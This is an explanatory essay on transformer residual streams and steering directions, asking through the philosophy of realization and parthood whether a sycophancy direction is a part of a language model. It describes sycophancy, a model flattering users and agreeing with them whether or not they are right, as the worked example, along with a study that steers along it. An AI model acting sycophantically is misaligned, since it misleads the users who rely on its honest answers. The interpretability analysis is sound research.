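# Whether directions in a language model's residual stream are parts of the network

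## Residual streams, directions and persona traits

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Most of the models in use are transformers, which turn each word or fragment of a word into a list of numbers and revise it in many small steps. Researchers trace traits of the character a model presents, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), to directions in the space of such lists. The question is whether such a direction is a part of the network, as a piston is a part of an engine, or something else, perhaps only a way of describing a state of the whole. This question bears on an older philosophical dispute about realization, the relation by which a thing has one property because certain other properties are present. Philosophers disagree about whether those other properties belong to the thing's parts or to the thing itself.

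### From tokens to the residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The transformer then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token. A vector here is an ordered list of numbers. The list has several hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A prompt of a hundred tokens starts out as a hundred vectors, one for each position in the text.

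The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the current one. If h₀ is the vector from the table and δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the outputs of the first three layers, the vector after those layers is

h₃ = h₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃

and so on up the stack. This running total is the residual stream. The picture of a transformer as a set of layers around such a stream goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights, and "writes" to it by adding its result.

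Attention and feed-forward layers process what they read from the stream differently. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of the short vectors, and multiplies that sum by a second matrix to return it to full length. This is how heads carry information from one position to another. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to full length. After the last block, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine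 each token's probability of coming next.

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and each token keeps its own vector, so the stream has a value after every layer and at every position. The value at one position and layer during one run is called an activation vector. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 64 blocks, produces 6,400 activation vectors on a hundred-token prompt, counting only the ends of blocks. These vectors change from run to run while the weights stay the same, so anyone who calls something in the stream a part of the network has to explain how a part can exist during one prompt and not another.

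Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and they set aside normalization, the rescaling that a real transformer applies to each vector before a layer reads it. Their description of the residual stream as a running sum still applies to ordinary transformers. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) gives the same formula for them, and *GHC* (2026) treats a single stream as the standard arrangement. In a newer design called hyper-connections, each token has several parallel streams, and learned coefficients determine how a layer draws its input from them and distributes its output among them. According to *GHC*, several recent large models use a simplified form in which the streams do not mix directly. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues released an open model with a related design and disabled its streams in turn to find out how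 each contributes. The question of whether directions are parts of the network also applies to these designs, because the parallel vectors can be joined end to end into one longer vector that has directions too. The persona research discussed below concerns models with one stream.

### Vectors, bases and projection

As a two-dimensional example, let h = (2, 1), an arrow that runs two units right and one unit up. Its coordinates, 2 and 1, depend on a basis, a set of reference vectors from which one can build every vector in the space in exactly one way. Here the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so h = 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1).

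To get the dot product of two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Let v = (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so its length, the square root of that number, is also 1, which makes v a unit vector. From here on, a direction is a unit vector in the space of possible activation vectors. The dot product of h and v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. That number measures how far h extends along v, and it lets one split h in two:

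h = 2v + (0.8, −0.6)

The term 2v = (1.2, 1.6) is the projection of h onto v, or the component of h along v. The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to v, which means that their dot product is zero (0.48 − 0.48 = 0).

The direction v lines up with neither axis, so adding 3v to h changes both coordinates, giving (3.8, 3.4). The component along v grows from 2v to 5v, and the remainder stays the same. Steering a model means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or removing one, which is the same arithmetic on a much longer list of numbers. But we can split h along any direction, not just v. With u = (0.8, 0.6), for example, the dot product with h is 2.2 and the remainder is different. Having a component of h along it therefore doesn't, by itself, make v special in the network.

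We can also change the basis. The vectors v and w = (−0.8, 0.6) are unit vectors at right angles, so they can serve as axes, and h has coordinates 2 and −1 along them. This changes the coordinates of vectors but not the vectors themselves, their lengths or their dot products.

### Whether the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary

If every choice of axes is equally good, there is no more reason to count a single coordinate of the residual stream as a part of the network than to count a slanted direction as one. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that no choice of axes is special, because one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In the example, the stored numbers (2, 1) would become (2, −1), but every dot product that a layer computes would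 stay the same.

Normalization complicates this. *ARO* (2026) finds the equivalence exact for RMSNorm, a common form of normalization that divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries, provided that the same rotation is applied to the embedding table, every layer and the final matrix. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) argues that LayerNorm, an older form, breaks the symmetry because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, and neither step commutes with an arbitrary rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) likewise counts such gains among the fixed objects that a rotation cannot simply pass through. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the gains and the subtraction can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out. This leaves only a rescaling of the whole vector,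 which works the same way in every basis. So a rotated model that computes the same function exists, though it may no longer contain a LayerNorm in its original form.

In practice, trained models do somewhat favour their coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 numbers. At a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if the model spreads its features over random directions. (A feature is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that the network is taken to represent.) The extremes persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that works the same way in every basis. Rotating a finished model of this kind hardly changed its performance. Models trained with a random rotation between the stream and the layers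 also performed as well as the baseline, although the extremes had vanished from the stream. The special coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training, and the model does not need them.

The main suspected cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm. It scales the change to each weight by that weight's own history, so it treats stored coordinates differently from directions that combine several coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus described the effect in a 2024 post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one. *Directions That Don't Drift* measured this difference for an attention problem, and with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, it was as large as the weights.

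Some of the favoured coordinates have an identifiable function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced the extreme coordinates in the last layer of many modern models to a crude heuristic of always predicting frequent words. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. Their targets included coordinates of other models, the responses of small regions of readers' brains, and linguistic features such as grammatical agreement. For each target, they found the single best-matching coordinate of the model under study and scored the match on new material. Then they rotated the model's axes at random and repeated the test. Between models, the average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all twelve pairings. They also searched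 for the rotation that gave the best match, and it beat the original axes in all twelve models on every target, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The original axes' advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and grew as training went on.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Across nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points, the rotation relating one stream to another was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. The two findings may be compatible. Between Pythia models of the same size, de Varda and colleagues found that the original axes had an advantage of only 0.009 to 0.017 in correlation by the end of training, and a statistic computed over a whole rotation could easily miss an effect that small. On either result, the coordinates are poor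 candidates for the network's natural pieces, since a model can do without them and most of what researchers look for isn't aligned with them.

### A direction for sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used about 2,000 opinion questions, each with a sycophantic answer and an honest one. For example, a user might write that she is a philosopher who believes all knowledge comes from experience, and ask the model to choose between answer A, which agrees with her, and answer B, which does not. They recorded the activation vector for each answer, averaged the vectors in each group, and subtracted the honest average from the sycophantic one. In two dimensions, if the sycophantic average were (2, 1) and the honest average (0.8, −0.6), the difference would be (1.2, 1.6), and scaling that to length 1 would give v = (0.6, 0.8). In Qwen 3 32B, they did this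 at layer 32 of 64.

If sycophancy "has" the direction v, then activation vectors extend further along v when the model flatters than when it is honest. This is true by construction for the questions that went into the average, so only new questions can test it. Researchers usually also make the causal claim that replacing h with h + αv, for some number α, makes the model more inclined to agree, or less inclined if α is negative. A persona trait is a stable tendency across many conversations, whereas an activation vector belongs to one moment in one conversation. The direction v links the two because the same v works for many prompts.

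A given trait may not have a direction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts this way. The success of steering supports the weak hypothesis, but the strong one is false for at least some models. For instance, there is evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

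### Four things that "direction" can mean

Someone who asks whether the sycophancy direction is a part of the model may have any of four things in mind.

"Direction" can mean a geometric line, the set of all multiples of a vector v. This line exists in the space of possible activation vectors whether or not any run produces a vector near it, and an untrained network of the same width has the same line. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use the word in roughly this way, for a one-dimensional space. They contrast slanted directions with neurons and attention heads, which anyone can identify from the network's own computation. The coefficients that define a slanted direction, such as 0.6 and 0.8, are not among the network's parameters, so a researcher has to work them out and supply them.

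The word "direction" can also refer to the component of a particular activation vector h along that line, such as 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), at one position and layer in one run. The component may be different at the next token. Unlike the line, it is a term in a sum that equals h, so it could be called a part of h. Even if that is right, showing that it is a part of the network would take a further argument.

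Another sense is the property of having a component of that size. The vectors (2, 1), (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.4, 2.8) all have this property, because each has a dot product of 2 with v. Things have properties rather than contain them, so the question here is what has this one. It might be the activation vector, or the model as a whole while it processes that token. Realization is a relation between properties, so this sense is closest to the philosophical dispute.

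The last things to consider are the hardware states that implement the numbers. Kelkar and colleagues ran their models on H100 graphics processors and stored each number in a 16-bit format. The memory cells are physical things with locations, and they hold the coordinates. The size of the component along v, which is 2, depends on all the coordinates together, so no cell has to hold it. A rotated copy of the model would store different numbers but still have a component of the same size along the rotated counterpart of v.

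The answer may depend on whether "direction" means a memory cell, a line, a component or a property. A memory cell is a part of a computer if anything is. A line seems to be the wrong kind of thing to be part of a machine, just as north is not part of a ship. Components and properties are harder cases, and Sharkey and colleagues give one reason to doubt that either is a part: directions in activation space interact with a network's mechanisms, but the weights and nonlinear functions implement those mechanisms. Whether that settles the matter depends on what counts as a part, and on whether the realizers of a trait have to belong to parts.

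## Flat and dimensioned realization

### Why philosophers introduced realization

Hilary Putnam brought realization into the philosophy of mind in 1960 by comparing minds with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract device defined by a table that specifies, for each state and input, what the device does and which state it enters next. The table does not specify whether the device consists of gears, valves or a clerk with a pencil, so any physical system that goes through the right transitions has the states in the table. According to Wilson's *Realization* (2004), Putnam claimed that mental states relate to brains as a machine's states relate to the physical system that has them, and that the relation should be no more puzzling for minds than for machines.

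Many philosophers want to say that pains, payments and the states of a Turing machine need nothing beyond the physical, although physics has no terms for them. Realization was meant to explain how this could be so. According to Polger and Shapiro's *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization* (2008), the original idea was that a physical object can belong to a kind that physics does not mention, provided that belonging depends on what the object can do and not on what it consists of. Someone can make a payment in coins or by cheque, and on this view pain can likewise have a different physical basis in a human and in an octopus. Philosophers call this multiple realization, meaning that one property has different realizers in different cases.

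A realizer is usually supposed both to necessitate and to explain the property it realizes. Baysan (2015), in *Realization relations in metaphysics*, points out that anything red and square must be red, but being red and square doesn't realize being red, because it doesn't explain being red. On most accounts, nothing realizes itself, two things can't realize each other, and if A realizes B and B realizes C, then A realizes C. Unlike an ordinary cause, a realizer is present at the same time as what it realizes.

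According to Endicott's *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization* (2016), most philosophers think Putnam used the word "realization" as a placeholder for a relation he had yet to specify. The flat and dimensioned accounts are two proposals for what that relation is.

### The flat view

The philosopher Carl Gillett calls an account of realization "flat" if it imposes two conditions. First, the realized property and its realizer must belong to the same individual, called their bearer. Second, the realizer must contribute every causal power that makes the realized property the property it is, though it may contribute others too. A causal power is what having a property enables a thing to do in given conditions. Roundness, for instance, enables a rigid thing to roll down a slope.

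In Jaegwon Kim's version, the realized property is functional, meaning that a causal role defines it. Being in pain, for example, might be having some property or other that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes wincing and distress. If the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, has those causes and effects in humans, then it is the role-playing property and realizes pain. The same person has both properties, so there is one bearer.

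Kim insisted that this involves no change of level. As Endicott explains in *Flat Versus Dimensioned* (2011), Kim distinguished orders of properties from levels of things. The property of having some property that plays a role is of a higher order than the property that plays it, but both belong to the same object. Changing levels requires moving to a different object, for example from a ten-kilogram table to the far lighter particles that make it up.

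In Sydney Shoemaker's 2001 version, which doesn't mention causal roles, a property X realizes a property Y when the powers that Y gives a thing are a subset of the powers that X gives it. Scarlet, for example, realizes red. A scarlet flag can do whatever a flag can do by being red, such as stopping a driver, and it can also match a scarlet curtain, which a crimson flag can't. The subset view appeals to anyone worried by Kim's argument that if a brain state already causes everything, the pain has nothing left to cause. If the pain's powers are among the brain state's powers, the two don't compete.

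Polger and Shapiro doubt that Kim or Shoemaker held the two conditions exactly as Gillett stated them, because Gillett stated them for property instances, while the passages he quoted from Kim and Shoemaker were about properties, or could have been. Hardness is a property that many things share, and one diamond's being hard is an instance of it. But Polger and Shapiro agree that on a flat view the realized property and its realizer must belong to the same individual.

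### The diamond

Gillett's counterexample, from his 2002 paper *The Dimensions of Realization*, is the hardness of a diamond. A diamond is hard because of how its carbon atoms are aligned and bonded. If their bonding and alignment realize its hardness, both flat conditions fail. The bearers differ, since the hardness belongs to the diamond and the bonding and alignment belong to its atoms. The powers also differ, since a diamond can scratch glass, whereas a carbon atom can hold a neighbouring atom in place but cannot scratch anything. Gillett thought that chemistry and biology, including neuroscience and genetics, were full of cases like this.

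He therefore proposed a definition under which the realizing properties and relations can belong to a thing's parts. A group of instances of properties or relations realizes a property of an individual s if and only if s has the powers distinctive of that property in virtue of the powers that the group contributes "to s or s's constituent(s)", and not the other way round. Here s is the diamond, the property is hardness, and the group consists of the bonds and positions of the atoms. The final clause makes the relation one-way, and it holds here because the atoms don't get their powers from the diamond's hardness. Dimensioned realization is the realization of a property of a whole by properties and relations of its parts.

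A flat theorist can answer that the diamond itself has the property of being made of carbon atoms aligned and bonded in a certain way. Gillett calls this structural property COMBO. It belongs to the diamond and contributes all the powers of hardness, so it meets both flat conditions. Gillett replied that the same problem arises one level down, since COMBO belongs to the diamond while the properties underlying it belong to particles such as quarks. In later work he argued that structural properties are superfluous. His example was an ion channel, a gate in the wall of a nerve cell that opens when its protein sub-units swivel. Biologists explain the opening by the sub-units and their arrangement, without mentioning a further property of being made up of sub-units arranged that way.

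Endicott finds neither reply decisive. Going down to quarks shows that the properties of parts belong in the account, but it doesn't show that COMBO should be left out. Structural properties are also useful for comparing different fields. For example, engineers build voltage-sensitive gates from parts quite different from those in a nerve cell, and a general theory of such gates needs something in each kind that plays the same role. He concludes that the flat and dimensioned accounts can both be true of the diamond, and he combines them in a single three-place relation. If he is right, the diamond is not a counterexample to the flat view, but it does show that the view is incomplete, because citing COMBO doesn't explain how the atoms make the diamond hard.

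Shoemaker objected on different grounds in 2007, arguing that a realizer should be sufficient for what it realizes, and that no property of a single atom is sufficient for the hardness of a diamond. He agreed that an account of realization needs to give the small parts some role, but not as realizers. Endicott answers that Gillett can treat the properties of the atoms as jointly sufficient. This seems right. If a property of one part of a language model were proposed as a realizer, it would then count as one member of a group of realizers, and somebody would have to identify the rest.

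### Gillett's 2007 revision

In *Understanding the New Reductionism* (2007), Gillett replaced the phrase "in virtue of" with two linked definitions, which Endicott quotes in full. Under the first, roughly, property instances in some individuals realize a property of a whole, given background conditions B, if and only if the powers they contribute together comprise the powers distinctive of that property, and not vice versa. Under the second, some powers comprise another power, given B, if and only if the mechanisms that result when those powers are triggered and manifested would together implement the mechanism that results when the other power is, and not vice versa.

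The ion channel, for example, has the property of being a voltage-sensitive gate, and one power distinctive of that property is the power to open when the surrounding charge changes. Each of the channel's protein sub-units has the power to swivel. The change in charge triggers both powers, which the sub-units manifest by swivelling and the channel manifests by opening. Gillett calls these processes mechanisms and says that the powers "ground" them.

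The swivelling of the sub-units implements the channel's opening, which means that it makes up the opening rather than causing it. The channel is open as soon as the sub-units have finished moving. Because the one process implements the other, the sub-units' powers to swivel comprise the channel's power to open. The sub-units' properties therefore realize the channel's property of being a voltage-sensitive gate.

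The word "together" in the definitions means that no single sub-unit has to open the channel. Because the definitions also use "would", realization can hold while nothing is happening. A closed channel is still a voltage-sensitive gate because its sub-units would swivel and open it if the charge changed. Similarly, a model can have a persona trait such as sycophancy even while it is answering a question about the boiling point of water.

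The background conditions are there because parts seldom suffice on their own. Endicott adopts the clause for his own account and lets B cover everything else the outcome requires, which for a nerve signal includes an undamaged sheath around the nerve fibre. Shoemaker dealt with the same problem by distinguishing a core realizer from a total realizer. In an example Baysan takes from him, C-fibres firing in a Petri dish are not enough for pain, so the firing is at most a core realizer, and a total realizer also includes the right kind of organism around it. For a language model, the weights are an obvious candidate for B, since an activation vector affects the output only if later layers process it. But putting the weights in B treats them as part of the setting rather than as realizers, and that choice needs a defence.

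Endicott also notices that triggering conditions appear in the definition of comprising but not in the definition of realization. He fixes this by counting the triggers as part of B.

### Two ambiguous wordings

Gillett's definitions leave it unclear whether a dimensioned realizer has to belong to a part. In the 2002 version, the realizers contribute powers "to s or s's constituent(s)". If they contribute powers to s directly, the definition does not require s to have any relevant parts. Suppose the whole model, while it processes a token, has the property of having a component of a certain size along the sycophancy direction. Any powers this property contributes go to the model itself, so on this wording the property could realize sycophancy even if directions are not parts of anything.

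Gillett seems to have wanted his definition to cover flat cases as well as part-whole cases. Endicott thinks this fits poorly with the rest of the theory. On the permissive reading, a single flat realizer could provide the whole explanation, although Gillett had argued against COMBO because such properties need an analysis in terms of parts. One could instead take the realizers to be properties of parts only. Endicott prefers a simpler solution, which is to define dimensioned realization purely in terms of parts and, if the word "realization" should also cover flat cases, to say that meeting either the flat or the dimensioned definition is enough.

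The 2007 definition has a similar phrase, placing the realizing property instances in the individuals y₁ to yₙ "(or individual x)", where x is the whole. Endicott nevertheless reads this version as purely part-whole. He notes that Gillett now writes "instances" where he had earlier written "instance(s)", so a single flat realizer no longer fits the definition. Endicott explains the words in parentheses by taking "in" spatially, so that an instance in a part is also in the whole that contains the part. Thomas Polger, in a 2010 paper that Endicott discusses, reads the revision, like the original, as covering cases with and without parts. He then objects that Gillett never says which relation between the bearers is explanatory. It might be identity, sharing the same matter, or the relation of part to whole.

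Neither reading fits the text perfectly. On Endicott's reading the parenthesis is redundant, since anything located in a part is already located in the whole. On Polger's reading it adds something, but the same sentence describes the bearers as "constituents/parts of x", and x is a part of itself only in the technical sense some logicians use. Gillett's later work favours Endicott's reading. *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science* (Gillett 2025) describes realization as a relation between a property of a whole and properties of its parts at the same time and place, with no alternative in parentheses. A purely part-whole account is also the only one that makes the question about directions interesting. If Polger's more permissive reading is right, "dimensioned" includes "flat", and a direction could be involved in dimensioned realization without anyone having shown that it is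 a part.

Saying that properties are "in" things also causes problems. Wilson compares it to thinking of properties as pins in a pincushion. This picture suits a property like mass, but a bond is a relation between two atoms, and it is hard to say which atom it is in. He worries that both the flat view and Gillett's alternative encourage people to imagine realizers as physically inside individuals, almost as parts of them. The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Someone finds that a model has a property, says the property is "in" the model, and then speaks of it as a part of the model.

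### The argument from multiple realization

Polger and Shapiro claim that Gillett's account contradicts itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. Only property instances have realizers, and at least one of them does. (They take this from Gillett's definition.)
2. Some things that have realizers are multiply realized. (This is a common assumption, which Gillett shares.)
3. No property instance is multiply realized.

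The first two premises imply that some property instances are multiply realized, which contradicts the third. Polger and Shapiro consider the third premise trivial. Hardness can occur in many places and have different realizers in each, but this diamond's being hard occurs only once, so it cannot have different realizers in different occurrences. They mention a possible exception, a long pain whose physical basis changes while it lasts. But an account of multiple realization that covered only such cases would leave out the familiar ones, like humans and octopuses.

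The weak point is the word "only" in the first premise. Gillett defined realization for property instances, but it doesn't follow that nothing else has realizers. Endicott (2010) replies to the argument in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion* by drawing a parallel with supervenience, the relation in which one set of facts cannot differ unless another set differs too. Kim defined supervenience for properties and then extended it to events, and nobody concludes from this that supervenience is incoherent. Under his linking definition, one event supervenes on another when the property involved in the first supervenes on the property involved in the second.

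Endicott does the same for dimensioned realization. He first defines it for properties. A group of properties dimension-realizes a further property when some object has the further property, the object's proper parts (parts other than the whole) have the properties in the group, and the distinct powers that the group gives the parts compose or otherwise determine the powers that the further property gives the object. A linking definition then extends the relation to instances. For example, if a certain kind of bonding and alignment realizes hardness, then these atoms' being bonded and aligned in that way realizes this diamond's being hard. Properties have realizers on this account, so the first premise is false. Endicott reports that Gillett told him privately that he also rejects the premise, for different reasons.

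One could reject the third premise instead. Richard Boyd suggested that a particular event might have had a different composition. If this diamond could have been hard in just the way it is with one carbon atom swapped for another, then a single instance of hardness has more than one possible set of realizers. That is a weaker kind of multiple realization than Polger and Shapiro had in mind, and Endicott's case doesn't depend on it.

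Endicott argues that realization can relate both properties and their instances because "realization" is a technical term, which philosophers can define in whatever way proves useful. Many philosophers refuse to extend causation in a similar way, insisting that events are causes and properties are not, but Endicott replies that "cause" is an ordinary word that comes with intuitions about its use. Baysan also adopts a version of the inclusive view, with one definition for properties, another for instances, and a rule for passing between them. This removes the contradiction and lets someone ask about sycophancy in general or about one model's sycophancy and expect the answers to fit together.

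Polger and Shapiro hold that realizers are concrete physical things, not properties or property instances, because properties by themselves don't do anything. On their account, a realizer of pain is a physical thing that does what pain does. In *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, Aizawa (2022) argues that their work contains two conceptions of realization, and that both face serious objections. On one, an individual realizes a kind by being a member of it. On the other, a kind realizes another kind by being a member of it. In his view, the flaws in their account don't undermine theories that treat property instances as realizers. Even if he is right, removing a rival to Gillett's account doesn't show that Gillett can explain how parts give a whole its powers, which was Polger and Shapiro's other main doubt.

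### Whether the account explains anything

Polger and Shapiro also accuse Gillett of begging the question with the diamond example. On a flat view, a realizer of hardness must have the powers distinctive of hardness. Bonds between atoms lack those powers, so a flat theorist never considered the bonds candidates. Excluding them counts against the flat view only if one already accepts that they are realizers.

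Gillett defends his account as describing the notion of realization implicit in scientific theories. In *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, Gillett (2010) argues that views like Shoemaker's poorly describe how some properties make up others in scientific explanations. He points out that the properties at different levels in these explanations are usually of quite different kinds, as swivelling is from being a gate. This is a good reason to want an account of part-whole relations, but a weaker reason to think that "realization" names one. Wilson observes that cognitive scientists hardly use the concept except when talking to philosophers or placing their work in a broader setting, so their usage can't settle whose concept it is.

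Baysan proposes that there are several realization relations, suited to different tasks. Polger and Shapiro had already rejected this sort of compromise, comparing it to saying that China has a different kind of democracy from the West. We can leave open which relations should be called "realization" here, because the choice of word doesn't affect whether a property of a model shares a bearer with its realizer, or whether it depends on properties of the model's parts.

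Polger and Shapiro's most serious charge is that the account is empty. Its explanation of why the properties of the atoms determine the hardness of the diamond is that the diamond is hard in virtue of those properties. They compare this to the stock example of a bad explanation, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. They add that "in virtue of" lumps together quite different relationships. Grains of sand contribute to a pile, the motion of molecules to the temperature of a gas, and a lever and a screw to a corkscrew, each in a different way. In a footnote on the 2007 revision, they say that it still seems only to name these relationships without explaining them.

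Endicott is much more sympathetic to Gillett but agrees with a good deal of this. He says that a theory of realization should define its key terms and explain what it sets out to explain. To test the 2002 definition, he asks how much of it an emergentist could accept. Emergentists hold that some wholes have powers that the powers of their parts don't explain, even if a brute law of nature links the two. They can grant that properties have instances, that properties confer causal powers, and that the properties of parts determine the properties of wholes. Only the phrase "in virtue of" separates Gillett's definition from their view, and Gillett doesn't define it.

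According to Endicott, the revision does no better. It defines realization in terms of "implementation" and "grounding" and leaves both undefined. Implementation is an especially awkward choice because philosophers and computer scientists often use the word as a synonym for realization, so the definition may be circular. Gillett replied that scientists use these concepts in packages and that he aimed to describe the package, not replace it. *Understanding Compositional Explanations in the Sciences* lists its members: comprising for powers, realization for properties, constitution for individuals and implementation for processes. Gillett counts fifteen characteristics they share. Endicott thinks this only widens the circle.

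Endicott repairs the definition by adding explanation to it. Properties of the proper parts of x realize a property of x, under background conditions B, when three conditions are met. First, the whole and the parts must have these properties. Second, it must be necessary that if the parts have theirs and B holds, the whole has its property. Third, the parts' having their properties, along with the powers those properties bring, must mechanistically explain why the whole has its property, and not vice versa. Emergentists can't accept the third condition, as Endicott intended.

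Many philosophers of science, however, reserve the word "mechanistic" for systems whose parts have different jobs and interact. Transmission between nerve cells qualifies, because no signal would get through if the ion channels and the transmitter molecules changed places. The mass of a pile of sand is at the other extreme, because the grains can change places freely and their masses add up. A diamond isn't a mechanism in this strict sense either. Endicott therefore prefers a broader definition, which accepts any explanation on the spectrum from simple sums to organized mechanisms. The broader definition matters for language models too, since the residual stream is a sum but the layers that read from it are not.

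The explanatory condition also answers a problem that Lawrence Shapiro raised in 2004. If every property of every part that helps to determine the whole counts as a realizer, then changing one quark in a nerve cell gives a new realization of its signalling, and multiple realization becomes trivial. On Endicott's account, the quark's properties don't count as realizers, because explanations of nerve signals don't go down to anywhere near the level of quarks.

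But explanation depends partly on what people want to know. Endicott says the parts of a dinosaur's heart realized its ability to pump blood even before there was anyone to explain it, because parts count as realizers if citing them would help someone understand the whole, whether or not anyone is around to do so. Polger and Shapiro could still object that all the understanding comes from the particular explanation and that "realization" is just a label for it. They may well be right, but the definition at least gives researchers something to look for, which "in virtue of" did not.

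### What a dimensioned account requires of a realizer

In his 2025 book, Gillett describes composition in the sciences as "joint role-filling", in which interrelated parts, spatially contained in a whole, together fill the role that defines the whole or one of its properties or activities. A muscle's strength, for example, comes from the small strengths of its cells and the relations between them. For a direction to help realize sycophancy in this way, the relevant property must belong to a proper part of the model. The geometric line along v is not a candidate, because it has no causal powers. The property of having a component of a certain size along v is a better candidate, but only if it belongs to something smaller than the whole model.

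Dimensioned realization also requires the bearer to have powers of its own. Carbon atoms and diamonds can each do things the other cannot, which is why the dimensioned account captures something about diamonds that the flat view misses. If the only power that a large component along v confers is to make the model flatter its users, that power looks like a power of the trait, as one would expect of a flat realizer.

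Whatever the bearer turns out to be, it must belong to a group whose properties are jointly sufficient for the trait under stated background conditions, and whose members make up the trait while the model has it. Gillett distinguishes this sharply from causation, which typically takes time and involves a transfer of energy or the exertion of a force. If a change in one layer leads to flattery only several tokens later, that shows the change is a cause, but further evidence is needed to show that the cause is also a realizer.

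Finally, if Endicott's repair is right, the proposed realizers must explain the trait. Anyone who proposes the component along v as a realizer must show that it explains the flattery in a way that the component along an arbitrary direction u does not.

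## What makes something a part of a system

On a dimensioned account, the realizers of a trait belong to parts of whatever has the trait, so the account is only as clear as the notion of a part. English uses the word "part" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), a survey of the formal theory of parts and wholes, gives as examples the handle of a mug, the left half of a cake, the outermost points of a perimeter and the first act of a play. It adds that "a part" often has a narrower meaning than "part" and refers to a component that exists as a separate unit. In this narrower sense, the remote control of a stereo is a part of the stereo, while the left half of a cake is just part of the cake.

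People who argue about whether something is a part usually have one or more of these requirements in mind:

1. Individuality: a part is a thing with properties and causal powers of its own.
2. Formal structure: a part of a part is a part of the whole, and a whole with one proper part has another that does not overlap it.
3. Location: a part takes up some of the space that the whole takes up, or some of its time.
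4. Definiteness: there is a fact about which way of dividing the whole is the right one.
5. Mechanism: a part does something that helps to explain what the whole does.

Five ordinary cases give different results:

| | Individuality | Formal structure | Location | Definiteness | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atom in a diamond | yes | yes | yes | yes, for explaining hardness | only in a broad sense |
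| Piston in an engine | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Whirlpool in a river | yes | yes | yes | yes, but with a vague edge | depends on what one is explaining |
| Redness of a ball | no, on most views | disputed | no | no | no |
| Committee of a parliament | yes | yes, unless every member sits on it | loosely | yes | yes |

### Things and their properties

A carbon atom has a mass and can bond to four neighbours, and a piston has a diameter and can compress gas. A whirlpool is a harder case because no particular water stays in it for long. It still has a width and a speed of rotation, and it can drag a canoe under, which the same water could not do if it were flowing straight. So a part need not keep the same material or last as long as the whole. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses even if none of its members could do so alone.

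A ball's redness has properties in a thin sense, since it is a colour and is darker than pink. But when a red ball stands out against the grass, the power to stand out belongs to the ball, which has that power because it is red. Some philosophers believe that every red ball has its own particular redness, called a trope, and that tropes are causes. On their view redness might count as a part, but that is a substantial metaphysical claim, and saying that the ball "has" redness does not establish it.

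### Transitivity and supplementation

Standard theories of parts start from three principles: everything is part of itself, any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing, and no two different things are parts of each other. Many orderings that have nothing to do with parts also satisfy all three, such as "less than or equal to" on the positive whole numbers.

Supplementation narrows the field. If x is a proper part of y, and so not y itself, then y has some part z that shares no part with x. In symbols, with P for "is part of", PP for "is a proper part of" and O for "overlaps":

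PPxy → ∃z(Pzy ∧ ¬Ozx)

If someone takes a piston out of an engine, some of the engine is left over. This wouldn't hold for the whole numbers if we treated "less than or equal to" as meaning "part of". Two things overlap when something is part of both, and 1 is less than or equal to every whole number, so all of them would overlap and there would never be a separate part left over.

The transitivity of parthood has apparent counterexamples. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but it sounds wrong to call the handle a part of the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that the example uses "part" in the narrower sense of "functional part", which can fail to be transitive even though "part" is transitive. The handle helps the door function and the door helps the house function, but it doesn't follow that the handle contributes directly to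 the house.

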